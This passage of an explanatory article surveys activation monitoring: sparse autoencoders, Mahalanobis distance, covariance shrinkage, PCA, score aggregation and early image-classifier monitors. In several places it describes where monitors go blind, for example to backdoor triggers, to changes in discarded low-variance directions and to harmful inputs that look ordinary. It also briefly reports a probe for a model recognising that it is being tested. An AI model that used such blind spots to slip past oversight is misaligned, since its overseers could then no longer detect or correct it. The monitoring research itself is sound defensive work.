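# Monitoring Many Neural Network Activations Together to Detect Changes in a Model's State

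## What activations are and what it means for a model's state to change

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. An automatic training process adjusts the weights until the program does its task well, and they then stay fixed. Activations are the numbers the network computes on its way from input to output, and they vary with the input. An activation monitor is any procedure that reads activations while the network runs and outputs a score or an alarm to help judge whether the network is operating normally. Researchers first built such monitors for image classifiers, but most recent work concerns large language models, the programs behind chat assistants.

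A network's output alone often doesn't show that something is wrong. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, note that a car's vision system has no correct answer to check itself against while the car is moving, so engineers must infer its errors from indirect signs. They also trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then showed them 10,000 pictures of clothing. The networks gave about 4,000 of these pictures a probability of at least 0.95 of being a particular digit.

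### Layers and the residual stream

A neural network computes in layers, one after another. In the simplest design, each layer consists of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products, and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative values into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. A layer's activations form a list, or vector, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. "Activation" can mean either the single number or the whole vector.

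A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer, whose layers each have two parts: an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block, which works on each token separately. Neither part replaces the token's vector. Each reads it, computes something, and adds the result back in. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*,

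$$\mathbf{r}^{(i)} = \mathbf{r}^{(i-1)} + \mathbf{a}^{(i)} + \mathbf{m}^{(i)}$$

where $\mathbf{r}^{(i)}$ is the token's vector after layer $i$, $\mathbf{a}^{(i)}$ is what the attention block adds and $\mathbf{m}^{(i)}$ is what the MLP block adds. This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and what one layer writes there persists until a later layer removes it. That makes it a convenient place to measure, since one vector at one depth holds the sum of everything the earlier layers have written for that token.

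Even a fairly small model has many activations to measure. Meta's Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). That makes 131,072 residual-stream numbers per token, or about 131 million for a thousand-token conversation. Each MLP block has another 14,336 neurons. The largest model in the family has 126 layers and a residual stream of 16,384 numbers, which makes over two million per token. Working out what these numbers mean is harder than recording them. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* notes that a researcher can log every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input.

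### Why one neuron seldom stands for one concept

Monitoring is hard partly because researchers usually can't find a single neuron that fires exactly when the model is, say, composing a threat. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web-server requests and Korean text. The newsletter Astral Codex Ten gives a toy example of what may be happening, in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". No neuron in this example has a meaning of its own, and researchers call this a distributed representation.

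One reason for this is that a language model has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens, and many more abstract ideas, in at most a few thousand dimensions (*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, 2025). *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) trained tiny networks to compress five features, meaning properties of the input that the network represents, into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were often present at the same time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rare enough, it stored all five as directions in a plane. Five directions in a plane can't all be at right angles to each other, so the presence of one feature looks like the faint presence of its neighbours, which is called interference. The paper calls this arrangement superposition, and cautions that it is very unclear how far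 results from such small networks carry over to real ones.

A shortage of room is only part of the reason a neuron responds to several situations. Bricken and colleagues describe a case with one neuron, either on or off, and four equally likely situations, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for the first situation, the model can give the correct token a probability of 1 there, but it must split its prediction evenly among three tokens in the other situations, for an average loss of about 0.8. If the neuron fires for the first two situations, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens and the loss falls to about 0.7, so training favours the neuron that responds to both.

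The case against reading single numbers is even stronger in the residual stream, because one could rotate all its axes, adjust the weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically even though every individual number has changed. So a change in what the model is doing may well appear as a small movement along a direction that involves thousands of numbers. If a direction involves all 4,096 numbers equally, moving one unit along it changes each number by only 1/64, which ordinary variation in that number can easily hide.

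Some behaviours do depend on only a few neurons. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 MLP neurons, out of hundreds of thousands in Llama 3.1 8B, account almost entirely for whether the model matches a verb to a singular or plural subject. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, report that a neuron's strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as those of purpose-built features, and that only its weaker and more varied activations mix several meanings. But subject–verb agreement is a narrow task built from template sentences, and someone monitoring for an unknown change can't assume it will appear in the strong activations that are easiest to interpret.

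### Separating the overlap with a sparse autoencoder

If features are directions that overlap, one can try to recover the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network that attempts this. It takes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$, computes a long list of feature values, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the vector from them:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

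Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a fixed direction for feature $i$, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how strongly that feature is present, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset. Training penalises the rebuilding error and, in the original version, the total size of the feature values, which pushes most of them to zero. Researchers then try to name a feature by looking at the texts on which it is strongest. Bricken and colleagues turned 512 neurons into 4,096 features this way, using eight billion recorded activation vectors. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) used a dictionary of about 512,000 features on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a rule that kept only the 64 largest per token during training. The method appeals for monitoring because it replaces thousands of unnamed quantities with a few dozen that may have names.

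The features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds may not be the ones the model uses. Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used synthetic data in which the experimenters had chosen them. In its more realistic setting, four SAE designs each explained 71% of the variance. The best recovered 43% of the true features, and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them the most frequent ones. A monitor that relies on SAE features may therefore miss rare events.

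Features also depend on the random starting point of training. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same activations from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. On average, a feature from one run reappeared in about 75% of the others, though some features almost never reappeared. Yet the unstable features of different runs covered much the same region of activation space. A monitor that tracks this region may therefore be more reliable than one that tracks a single unstable feature.

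Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trace part of the instability to a few enormous values that appear at certain positions and often have little to do with content. In the middle layers of the ten models they examined, 70% to 99.9% of all variance lay along one direction. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. A monitor that adds up raw distances could have the same problem and measure little besides changes along that direction.

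### Four changes of state

A monitor needs a reference for "normal". This reference is the trusted set, the examples on which the operator believes the model behaves normally. If that belief is wrong, the monitor will learn the fault as part of the norm. People use "change of state" for at least four kinds of change, and what to compare with the reference depends on which kind is at issue.

An anomalous input is a single odd case, such as a photograph of a shoe fed to a machine that reads cheques. To detect one, a monitor compares the input's activations with the pattern of the trusted set, and it must check combinations of values as well as single values. If two neurons normally rise and fall together, a high reading on one with a low reading on the other is strange even when each is within its usual range. Measures such as the Mahalanobis distance account for these correlations.

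Suppose instead that one in twenty messages to a bank's chat assistant has always been in Spanish, and that the proportion rises to one in three after the bank opens new branches. The trusted set already contains many Spanish messages, so no single message is unusual, and a detector of anomalous inputs may never flag the change. This kind of change is a shift, and detecting it requires comparing two collections of activations, such as last month's and this month's.

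Drift builds up gradually. For example, a tutoring assistant might start an evening by giving a student hints and end it by writing out whole answers, with no single reply where the change happens. A natural way to detect drift is to compare late activations with early ones in the same conversation. Because activations can also change when the topic shifts or the text grows longer, one also needs to know how much they usually change in other conversations of that length.

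The fourth kind of change alters the weights, as when a phone's assistant installs an update and then handles the same question differently. To detect it, one can run identical inputs through the old and new versions and compare the activations pair by pair, so that the input can't explain the difference. A backdoor, which is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present, may leave little trace in this comparison if the test inputs lack the trigger. The method is also limited for models trained separately, which may use unrelated axes because the residual stream can be rotated freely. Training a new SAE for each version would add differences caused only by the random initialization, which is a reason to apply the same SAE to both.

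### What a detector knows, and how to score it

Some detectors are built only from trusted reference data, without any abnormal examples. Cheng and colleagues describe one that records which neurons in a layer are on and which are off for each reference example. It flags any input whose on-off pattern is not in the record. A more tolerant version flags an input only if its pattern differs from every recorded pattern by more than a set number of neurons. Other detectors are trained on labelled examples of both normal and abnormal inputs. One such detector is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations from passages that people have given labels such as "harassing" or "harmless".

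A probe is trained to detect something people have labelled, so it may miss a problem nobody labelled. A detector built on the trusted set can catch unexpected problems, but it also flags harmless inputs that are merely new, such as the first customer message written in verse. If researchers choose the detector's layer or alarm threshold by checking which choice best catches known abnormal cases, the detector relies on labels too.

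Either way, the detector produces a score, and two measures of its performance are common in the literature. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the fraction of pairs of one abnormal and one normal case in which the abnormal case scores higher. Suppose three abnormal cases score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four normal ones score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The abnormal case scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Random guessing would give about 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1. The false-positive rate is the share of normal cases that the detector flags, and it depends on the threshold. A threshold of 0.6 catches two of the three abnormal cases and flags one of the four normal cases, a false-positive rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 catches the same two abnormal cases and flags no normal ones.

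A detector can have a high AUROC and still be unusable. If one in every hundred normal conversations scores above all the abnormal ones and the rest score below them, the AUROC is 0.99. But a threshold low enough to catch any abnormal conversations also flags 1% of normal ones. On a service with a million conversations a day, 100 of them abnormal, that means about 10,000 false alarms a day and at most 100 correct detections.

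### What each kind of evidence can show

Statistical theory can establish what a monitor could detect under stated assumptions about how activations vary, but not whether a real network meets those assumptions. In experiments where researchers plant the changes themselves, they can count exactly how many the monitor detects and how many it misses. However, planted faults may not resemble faults that arise on their own.

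Labelled tests show only that activations contain enough information to tell two groups apart. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's tests, some neurons' activations correlated with particular two-word phrases without representing them. They used these neurons to detect the phrases and got an average AUROC of 0.988, but the text that most strongly activated each chosen neuron almost never contained the phrase.

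Researchers can intervene by deliberately changing activations and observing how the model's behaviour changes, which can show that the model uses what the monitor reads. When Arora and colleagues held every neuron outside their chosen group at its average value, the model's verb agreement survived, but it collapsed when they did the same to the group itself. Astral Codex Ten recounts a similar check at Anthropic, which used a probe to look for signs that its Mythos model had recognised a test, then suppressed that signal to see what the model would do without it. Only deployment tests a monitor on real traffic, with the real proportion of abnormal cases and the real work of investigating false alarms, but it rarely reveals how many cases the monitor missed.

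## Statistical theory: what many measurements can detect together

A monitor that takes a single reading, such as the activation of one neuron, can express how unusual that reading is as a z-score. It subtracts the average reading on the trusted set and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how far readings usually stray from that average:

$$z = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

If the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, a reading of 14 has a z-score of 2. When readings follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), about 4.6% of them lie at least that far above or below the average. But a network produces thousands of readings per token, and an operator needs one number for how unusual they are together. Adding up the squared z-scores gives such a number, but it is misleading when readings rise and fall together.

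### The Mahalanobis distance

Suppose a monitor reduces each of two layers to one score and rescales both scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the trusted set. The scores have a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. One input produces scores of (+2, +2) and another produces (+2, −2). The squared scores add up to 8 for both inputs, even though only the second breaks the usual pattern.

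The way round this is to replace the two scores with two combinations that don't vary together, namely their sum and their difference. If the correlation is $r$, the sum has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of $2(1+r)$ and the difference has a variance of $2(1-r)$. Squaring each combination, dividing by its variance and adding the results gives

$$D^2 = \frac{(z_1+z_2)^2}{2(1+r)} + \frac{(z_1-z_2)^2}{2(1-r)}$$

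With $r = 0.9$, the two denominators are 3.8 and 0.2. For (+2, +2), the squared distance is 16/3.8 + 0, or about 4.2. For (+2, −2), it is 0 + 16/0.2, or 80. In both cases, each layer on its own is two standard deviations from its mean.

$D$ is the Mahalanobis distance. The Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis, who wanted to compare groups of people by measurements of their skulls, set it out in *On the generalized distance in Statistics* (1936). For any number of readings, the formula is

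$$D^2 = (\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of readings, $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the list of their averages and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. This matrix is a square table with the variance of each reading on its diagonal and, everywhere else, the covariance of a pair of readings, a measure of how much the two vary together. Multiplying by the inverse matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ does for many readings what dividing by $\sigma^2$ does for one, and with a single reading the formula reduces to $z^2$.

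Raising an alarm based on distance requires a threshold. If normal activations follow a multivariate normal distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions, then $D^2$ follows a known distribution called chi-square. Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020), in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, use it to convert any false-positive rate the operator will accept into a threshold. For two readings and a rate of 5%, the threshold on $D^2$ is 5.99. The (+2, +2) input falls below it, and about 12% of normal inputs are at least as far out. Only about four in a billion billion would be at least as far out as (+2, −2). That last figure is unreliable because real activations may not follow a bell curve so far from the average, but (+2, −2) is still clearly much more unusual than (+2, +2).

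### Too few examples for too many dimensions

The formula assumes that the operator knows $\Sigma$, but in practice the operator has to estimate it from the trusted set. For a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, $\Sigma$ has 4,096 × 4,097 / 2 = 8,390,656 distinct entries. A trusted set of 200 examples contains 200 × 4,096 = 819,200 numbers, less than a tenth as many.

Geometrically, 200 points can vary along at most 199 independent directions once their average is subtracted. The examples don't vary in the remaining 3,897 directions, so the estimated variance there is zero and the formula requires dividing by zero.

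More data helps only slowly. Ledoit and Wolf (2004) explain in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices* that even when examples outnumber dimensions, inverting the estimated matrix can greatly amplify its errors. The largest estimated variances come out too large and the smallest too small. Suppose the true variance is exactly 1 in all 4,096 directions and the operator has 16,384 examples, four for each dimension. The estimates will still range from about 0.25 to 2.25, according to a formula by the mathematicians Marčenko and Pastur. An ordinary movement along a direction with an estimated variance of 0.25 then counts four times as much as it should.

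### Diagonal covariance, shrinkage and projection

The simplest remedy is to keep the 4,096 variances and set every covariance to zero, which leaves a diagonal matrix. Two hundred examples are enough to estimate each standard deviation to within about 5%. But the distance is then the sum of squared z-scores again, so both inputs in the two-layer example get a score of 8.

Rippel and colleagues measured how much ignoring correlations can worsen detection. They took image classifiers already trained on everyday photographs, ran them on a public collection of images for testing industrial inspection, and scored each test image by its distance from the defect-free ones. At the best layer, the average AUROC over the collection's 15 categories was 0.829 for plain distance from the average, 0.851 for the diagonal distance, which also uses variances, and 0.967 for the distance that uses both variances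 and correlations. Most of the gain therefore came from the correlations.

They had to estimate those correlations from small sets of images, and for this they used the method that Ledoit and Wolf had proposed. It is called shrinkage, and it takes a weighted average of the estimated covariance matrix $S$ and a much simpler matrix:

$$\Sigma^* = (1-\rho)\,S + \rho\, m I$$

Here $m$ is the average of the estimated variances and $I$ is the identity matrix, so $mI$ describes uncorrelated readings that all have the same variance. The weight $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1. The weight that minimizes the expected squared error of $\Sigma^*$ is the expected squared error of $S$ divided by the expected squared distance between $S$ and $mI$. Computing it exactly requires the true covariance, but Ledoit and Wolf showed how to estimate it from the same data. The less reliable $S$ is, the larger the weight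 on $mI$. $\Sigma^*$ is invertible whenever $\rho$ is above zero.

Shrinkage can make an unusual input stand out less. A later paper by the same two statisticians, *Nonlinear shrinkage estimation of large-dimensional covariance matrices* (2012), gives the example of a weight of 0.5, which moves every estimated variance halfway to the overall average. In the two-layer example, the variance is 1.9 along the diagonal line where both scores rise together and 0.1 along the line where one rises as the other falls. Moving these halfway to their average of 1 gives 1.45 and 0.55. The squared distance of (+2, +2) rises from 4.2 to 5.5, and that of the unusual input, (+2, −2), falls from 80 to 14.5, so the unusual input still stands out, but by much less.

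The loss could be far worse in a language model, where a single direction sometimes carries nearly all the variance of a layer. If one direction carries 99% of the variance in a layer of 4,096 dimensions, every other direction has, on average, about a hundredth of the overall average variance $m$. A weight of 0.1 raises that to about 0.11$m$, eleven times the true value, so a change along one of those directions contributes about one eleventh as much to $D^2$ as it would with the true variance. Removing or rescaling the dominant direction before shrinking avoids most of this. The 2012 paper offers a more flexible method that corrects each estimated variance by its own amount, though it notes that the simpler method captures most of the possible improvement when dimensions greatly outnumber examples. That improvement is in total squared error, which depends mainly on the large variances, whereas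 an anomaly detector depends mainly on the small ones because it divides by them.

A third remedy is projection, which measures distance along only some directions. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, had too few examples for one of their detectors, so they first projected the activations onto the directions in which the trusted set varied at all. A detector that does this cannot detect changes outside the chosen directions. If 200 examples leave 199 usable directions out of 4,096, a change in a random direction keeps on average 199/4,096, or about 5%, of its squared length.

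Using all 199 directions is also a mistake, because each of the 200 examples used in the fit then gets the same squared distance, 199²/200 or about 198, whatever the examples are. An operator therefore has to keep far fewer directions than examples and set the alarm threshold using examples that were not used in the fit.

Monitors can combine these remedies. Layerwise convergence fingerprinting, introduced in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026), uses a diagonal distance within each layer and shrinkage across the layer scores. For a 32-layer model, the covariance matrix across layers has only 528 distinct entries, so 200 examples give a much better estimate of it than of a matrix covering every activation. The score does not include correlations between individual activations within a layer.

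### Principal component analysis and its blind spot

Projection requires someone to choose the directions, and the usual way to do so is principal component analysis (PCA), which Karl Pearson introduced in 1901 and Harold Hotelling developed further in the 1930s. It has four steps:

1. Subtract the trusted-set average from every activation vector.
2. Estimate the covariance matrix of the vectors.
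3. Find the direction along which the vectors vary most. Among the directions at right angles to it, find the one with the most remaining variation, and continue in this way. In the language of linear algebra, these directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the variances along them are its eigenvalues.
4. Keep the first few directions, called principal components, and describe each new activation vector by its positions along them.

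In the two-layer example, the first component is the line along which both scores rise together. It accounts for 1.9 of the total variance of 2, or 95%. Analysts often keep just enough components to cover 95% of the variance, which here means keeping the first and dropping the second. The input (+2, −2) has a squared distance of 80 when both components are used, but its position along the first is zero, so dropping the second makes it indistinguishable from the average of the trusted set.

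This is PCA's blind spot. It keeps the directions in which normal activations vary a lot, and it discards those in which they hardly vary, where even a small movement would be strange. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, make the connection explicit by writing the Mahalanobis distance in terms of principal components:

$$D^2 = \sum_i \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

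where $y_i$ is the input's position along component $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is the normal variance along it. Dropping the components with the smallest $\lambda_i$ removes exactly the terms that the formula multiplies by the most.

They then checked whether this matters in a real network. They trained a classifier on small photographs of ten kinds of object and tested whether its final 512 activations could be used to detect photographs of house numbers. The first nine components contained about 70% of the variance. A distance using only those nine had an AUROC of 0.881, while a distance using only the other 503 had 0.941, slightly more than the 0.939 from all 512. But a simple classifier recognised objects with 94.1% accuracy using either the first nine components or all 512, and with only 20.5% accuracy using the other 503. So the components most useful for recognising objects were not the most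 useful for detecting foreign inputs.

Rippel and colleagues reached the same conclusion about defects in their inspection images, where low-variance components alone could preserve the detector's performance. Both results concern image classifiers, and neither shows that every change of interest lies in low-variance directions. A change could also lie along a high-variance direction. PCA would then be a good choice because it leaves out thousands of readings that would only add noise.

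But the quiet directions are also the ones whose variances are hardest to estimate from a small trusted set. If an estimate is too low, ordinary inputs will seem strange. Rippel and colleagues found that keeping only the high-variance components lowered the false-positive rate but missed more defects. A compromise is to keep the leading components and add the squared length of the rest of the vector as one more score. In the two-layer example, this score is 8 for the (+2, −2) input and averages 0.1 for normal inputs, so the operator catches the change without estimating each small variance separately.

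### Adding the scores or taking the largest

Suppose a monitor produces one score for each of 32 layers, where a higher score is more suspicious. On normal inputs, the scores are independent and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The operator will accept false alarms on 5% of normal inputs.

A 5% threshold for one score is 1.645. If an alarm sounds whenever any of 32 independent scores crosses that threshold, about 81% of normal inputs will trigger it, because the chance that all 32 scores stay below it is 0.95³², or about 19%. This is the problem of multiple comparisons. The standard solution, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% equally among the scores. Each gets 0.05/32, or about 0.16%, which raises the threshold to 2.955. Independent scores then give a false alarm on 4.9% of normal inputs, and the rate can't exceed 5% however the scores are correlated.

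The alternative is to add the scores. The variances of independent scores add, so the sum of 32 scores has a variance of 32 and a standard deviation of √32, or 5.66. The threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is 1.645 × 5.66 = 9.31.

If a change raises every layer's score by 1, the average of the sum rises by 32, to 22.7 above its threshold. That is about four of the sum's standard deviations, so a monitor that uses the sum detects the change more than 99.9% of the time. A monitor that uses the largest score detects the change if at least one layer's score crosses 2.955. Each layer has a 2.5% chance of doing so, because its score has to be at least 1.955 above its new average. The chance that at least one of the 32 layers crosses is therefore 1 − 0.975³², or about 56%.

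If instead one layer's average score rises by 5 and the others don't change, the average sum also rises by only 5, or 0.88 of its standard deviation, and the sum crosses its threshold about 22% of the time. The affected layer's score now averages 5, well above the largest-score threshold of 2.955, so the largest score triggers an alarm about 98% of the time.

The squared Mahalanobis distance is a third option. For independent scores it is the sum of their squares, with a 5% threshold of 46.2 for 32 scores. The chi-square distribution gives its detection rates, and they fall between those of the other two methods:

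| Change in 32 independent scores | Sum | Sum of squares | Largest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every layer rises by 1 | over 99.9% | about 91% | about 56% |
| One layer rises by 5 | about 22% | about 80% | about 98% |

The plain sum is best at detecting the spread-out change because it is designed for the case where every score rises. If half the layers' scores rise by 1 and half fall by 1, the changes cancel and the sum detects them only 5% of the time, which is its false-alarm rate. The sum of squares still detects them 91% of the time.

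These differences grow with the number of readings. If each of 4,096 independent readings moves by a quarter of a standard deviation, far too little to notice in any one of them, the sum of squares detects the change about 87% of the time. A corrected test on the largest reading, in either direction, detects it about 8% of the time. If one reading moves by 5 standard deviations and the others don't move, the sum of squares detects the change about 9% of the time and the corrected test about 75%.

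*Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2010) describes the general case for a very large number of readings $p$. If only one reading changes, it must shift by around $p^{1/4}$ standard deviations for the sum of squares to detect the change, but only around $\sqrt{2 \log p}$ for a test based on the largest reading. For the 131,072 residual-stream numbers that a model like Llama-3-8B computes per token, these thresholds are about 19 and 5 standard deviations.

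They also work out which test is best when more readings change. If at least $\sqrt{p}$ of them change, essentially no test beats the sum of squares. If at most $p^{1/4}$ change, essentially no test beats using the largest reading. With 4,096 readings, these limits are 64 and 8. In between, both methods can fail where a third, higher criticism, succeeds. It counts the readings beyond a given level, compares the count with what chance would produce, repeats this for many levels, and keeps the most surprising result. Among 4,096 independent readings, chance puts about 186 beyond two standard deviations. Finding 230 there would be 3.3 standard deviations too many, even if no single reading stood out. These results are for the limit of very large $p$, so 64 and 8 are only rough guides. An operator who doesn't know how many readings a change will affect can run more than one test and divide the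 permitted false alarms among them.

### What correlation does to these figures

Neighbouring layers of a transformer share a residual stream, so their scores are unlikely to be independent. Suppose every pair of the 32 scores has a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the sum is then 32 + 32 × 31 × 0.5 = 528, and its standard deviation is 23.0, compared with 5.66 for independent scores. If the operator keeps the old threshold of 9.31, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 34%.

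Correcting the threshold to 1.645 × 23.0 = 37.8 restores the 5% rate, but the sum loses most of its power. When every layer rises by 1, the sum still rises by 32, but that is now only 1.39 standard deviations, so the monitor detects the change about 40% of the time. With this correlation, even an unlimited number of layers would raise the detection rate to only about 41%, because averaging doesn't remove a fluctuation that all the scores share.

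The Mahalanobis distance does much worse than the plain sum in this case. A uniform rise looks just like the shared fluctuation that the distance treats as normal, so the distance's detection rate falls from 91% to about 8%. Correlation helps, however, when a single layer's score rises by 5. The other 31 scores can then be used to predict what that layer's score should have been, and the distance detects the change about 99% of the time, up from 80% with independent scores. Accounting for correlations therefore makes a monitor more sensitive to changes that break the usual pattern and less sensitive to changes that follow it.

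To detect a uniform rise more reliably, a monitor needs readings that don't share the same fluctuation, which it can get from other inputs. Batch tests pool readings across many inputs, while CUSUM (cumulative sum) adds up small excesses over time. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that deployed language models need monitoring that accumulates evidence over time, as CUSUM does.

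### Unusual is not the same as harmful

None of these methods uses any information about harm. In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that, for a given false-alarm rate, the best test ranks each input by the probability of its readings in a harmful state divided by their probability in a normal state. A trusted set can only be used to estimate the second probability. Using distance from normal as the score in effect assumes that harmful states are spread evenly over all possible activations.

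That guess can be wrong in two ways. A harmless input can be unusual just because it is new, such as the first customer message written in verse. And if a customer-service model helps a fraudster write a polite, conventional request to change a supplier's bank details, its activations may look like those for any other business letter. If harmful inputs produce the same distribution of distances as normal ones, a monitor with a 5% false-positive rate catches only 5% of them, the same share it would catch by flagging 5% of inputs at random.

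A state can also be unusual because it is too close to the average. If 4,096 readings follow a multivariate normal distribution, nearly all normal inputs have a squared distance within a few hundred of 4,096. An input with a squared distance of 3,000 would be about twelve standard deviations too low, and a monitor that flags only large distances would miss it. A second threshold at the low end would catch this input but not harmful inputs whose distances are typical.

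Min and colleagues found this overlap in two of the models they had backdoored, where the bad behaviour also appeared on inputs without the trigger. In those models, even the most informative single layer separated inputs with the trigger from those without it at an AUROC of only about 0.67, and a better estimate of the covariance matrix can't recover a difference that the activations don't contain.

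## Experiments with known input shifts in image classifiers

Researchers used image classifiers for many of the early experiments on whether a real network's activations contain a detectable difference, because an experimenter can blur, rotate or remove as many pictures as the test requires. From 2018 onwards, some researchers built monitors that check each picture as it arrives, while others tested whether a whole batch had changed.

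### Recording which neurons are on

In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) introduced the on-off monitor, which flags any pattern of active neurons missing from its record. They chose a layer near the output and counted a neuron as on if its activation was above zero. After training, they ran the training images through the network and kept a separate record of patterns for each class, using only correctly classified images. If the network later labels a picture "stop sign", the monitor raises an alarm unless the picture's pattern is in the stop-sign record.

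Forty neurons can form about a trillion on-off patterns, so a harmless picture can easily produce one that the training images never did. Cheng and colleagues therefore let a pattern differ from a recorded one in a few neurons. They tried several tolerances on handwritten digits and German road signs:

| Images | Differences allowed | Share flagged | Share of flagged images the network had misclassified |
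|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 7.7% | 10.7% |
| Digits | 1 | 2.0% | 21.9% |
| Digits | 2 | 0.6% | 31.7% |
| Road signs | 0 | 32.9% | 10.1% |
| Road signs | 1 | 15.0% | 19.4% |
| Road signs | 2 | 7.1% | 41.2% |
| Road signs | 3 | 4.6% | 54.5% |

The strictest road-sign monitor flagged about 33% of images, although the network misclassified about 3%. Nine in ten of its alarms were for signs the network had classified correctly. Allowing three differences removed 86% of the alarms and kept three quarters of the mistakes that the strict version had caught. On the digits, where the network misclassified 1.19% of images, allowing differences lost a larger share of the caught mistakes. Multiplying the last two columns shows that the strict monitor caught about 69% of the network's mistakes, and the version allowing two differences caught about 16%.

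The road-sign monitor covered only the stop-sign class and 21 of the layer's 84 neurons, so its figures don't show how well a monitor for all 43 kinds of sign would work. The experiment also used ordinary images, so it measured whether unfamiliar activation patterns accompany mistakes but not how the monitor would react to a new kind of input.

### Boxes around normal values

In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) tried storing patterns for a layer of 84 neurons, but their laptop ran out of memory. They kept the separate reference for each class but replaced the patterns with the lowest and highest values that each neuron reaches.

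In a small example from Henzinger and colleagues, five training images of one class give two neurons the values (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30) and (0, 0.39). The first neuron ranges from 0 to 0.04 and the second from 0.27 to 0.39, and these ranges form a box. The monitor raises an alarm if the network assigns a new image to this class but the image's values fall outside the box. Storing a box takes two numbers per neuron, regardless of the number of training images. Since one large box can enclose a lot of empty space, they first divided each class into clusters and drew a box around each cluster. They also monitored several layers and accepted an image only if its values fell inside one of the class's boxes at every monitored layer.

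They trained networks on some of the classes in a dataset and used the remaining classes as novelties. As with the digit networks that were shown clothing, the network's own confidence was a poor indicator of novelty. When they added the test images of known classes to the reference data, the boxes still detected nearly as many novelties. False alarms necessarily disappeared, because a box always contains the images used to build it.

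A box checks each neuron separately, so, like a sum of squared z-scores, it ignores correlations. Henzinger and colleagues also tried a shape they called an octagon, which limits the sum and the difference of every pair of neurons. On digits, octagons at one layer took 121 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for boxes at four layers. The octagons also caught fewer novelties and raised more false alarms. But the boxes used three more layers, so this comparison doesn't show that correlations are unimportant.

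False alarms were still a problem outside standard datasets. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) describes a monitor for a network that plotted a route from camera images on a laboratory race track. Small changes, such as differences in light at different times of day, could trigger false alarms, and Cheng considered a rate of about 1% too high for autonomous driving. To reduce them, Cheng calculated the range of values each neuron could take if a training image changed slightly, and built the reference from the ranges for all the training images. This method works for both on-off patterns and boxes.

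In a preliminary test, the change cut false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125% of images, while the monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. With a camera taking 30 images a second, a rate of 0.125% would still produce a false alarm every 27 seconds on average. Cheng also found monitors that never gave a false alarm, but some rarely gave any alarm.

Maintaining a reference for each class is harder for a language model because it chooses its next token from tens of thousands of candidates. Min, Pham and Sun's layerwise fingerprinting also compares several layers with trusted examples, but it uses distances and correlations between layers instead of boxes.

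### Testing whether two collections differ

To detect a shift, such as a rise in the proportion of night-time photographs, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared a reference collection with a new one. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Reduce each image to a small set of numbers.
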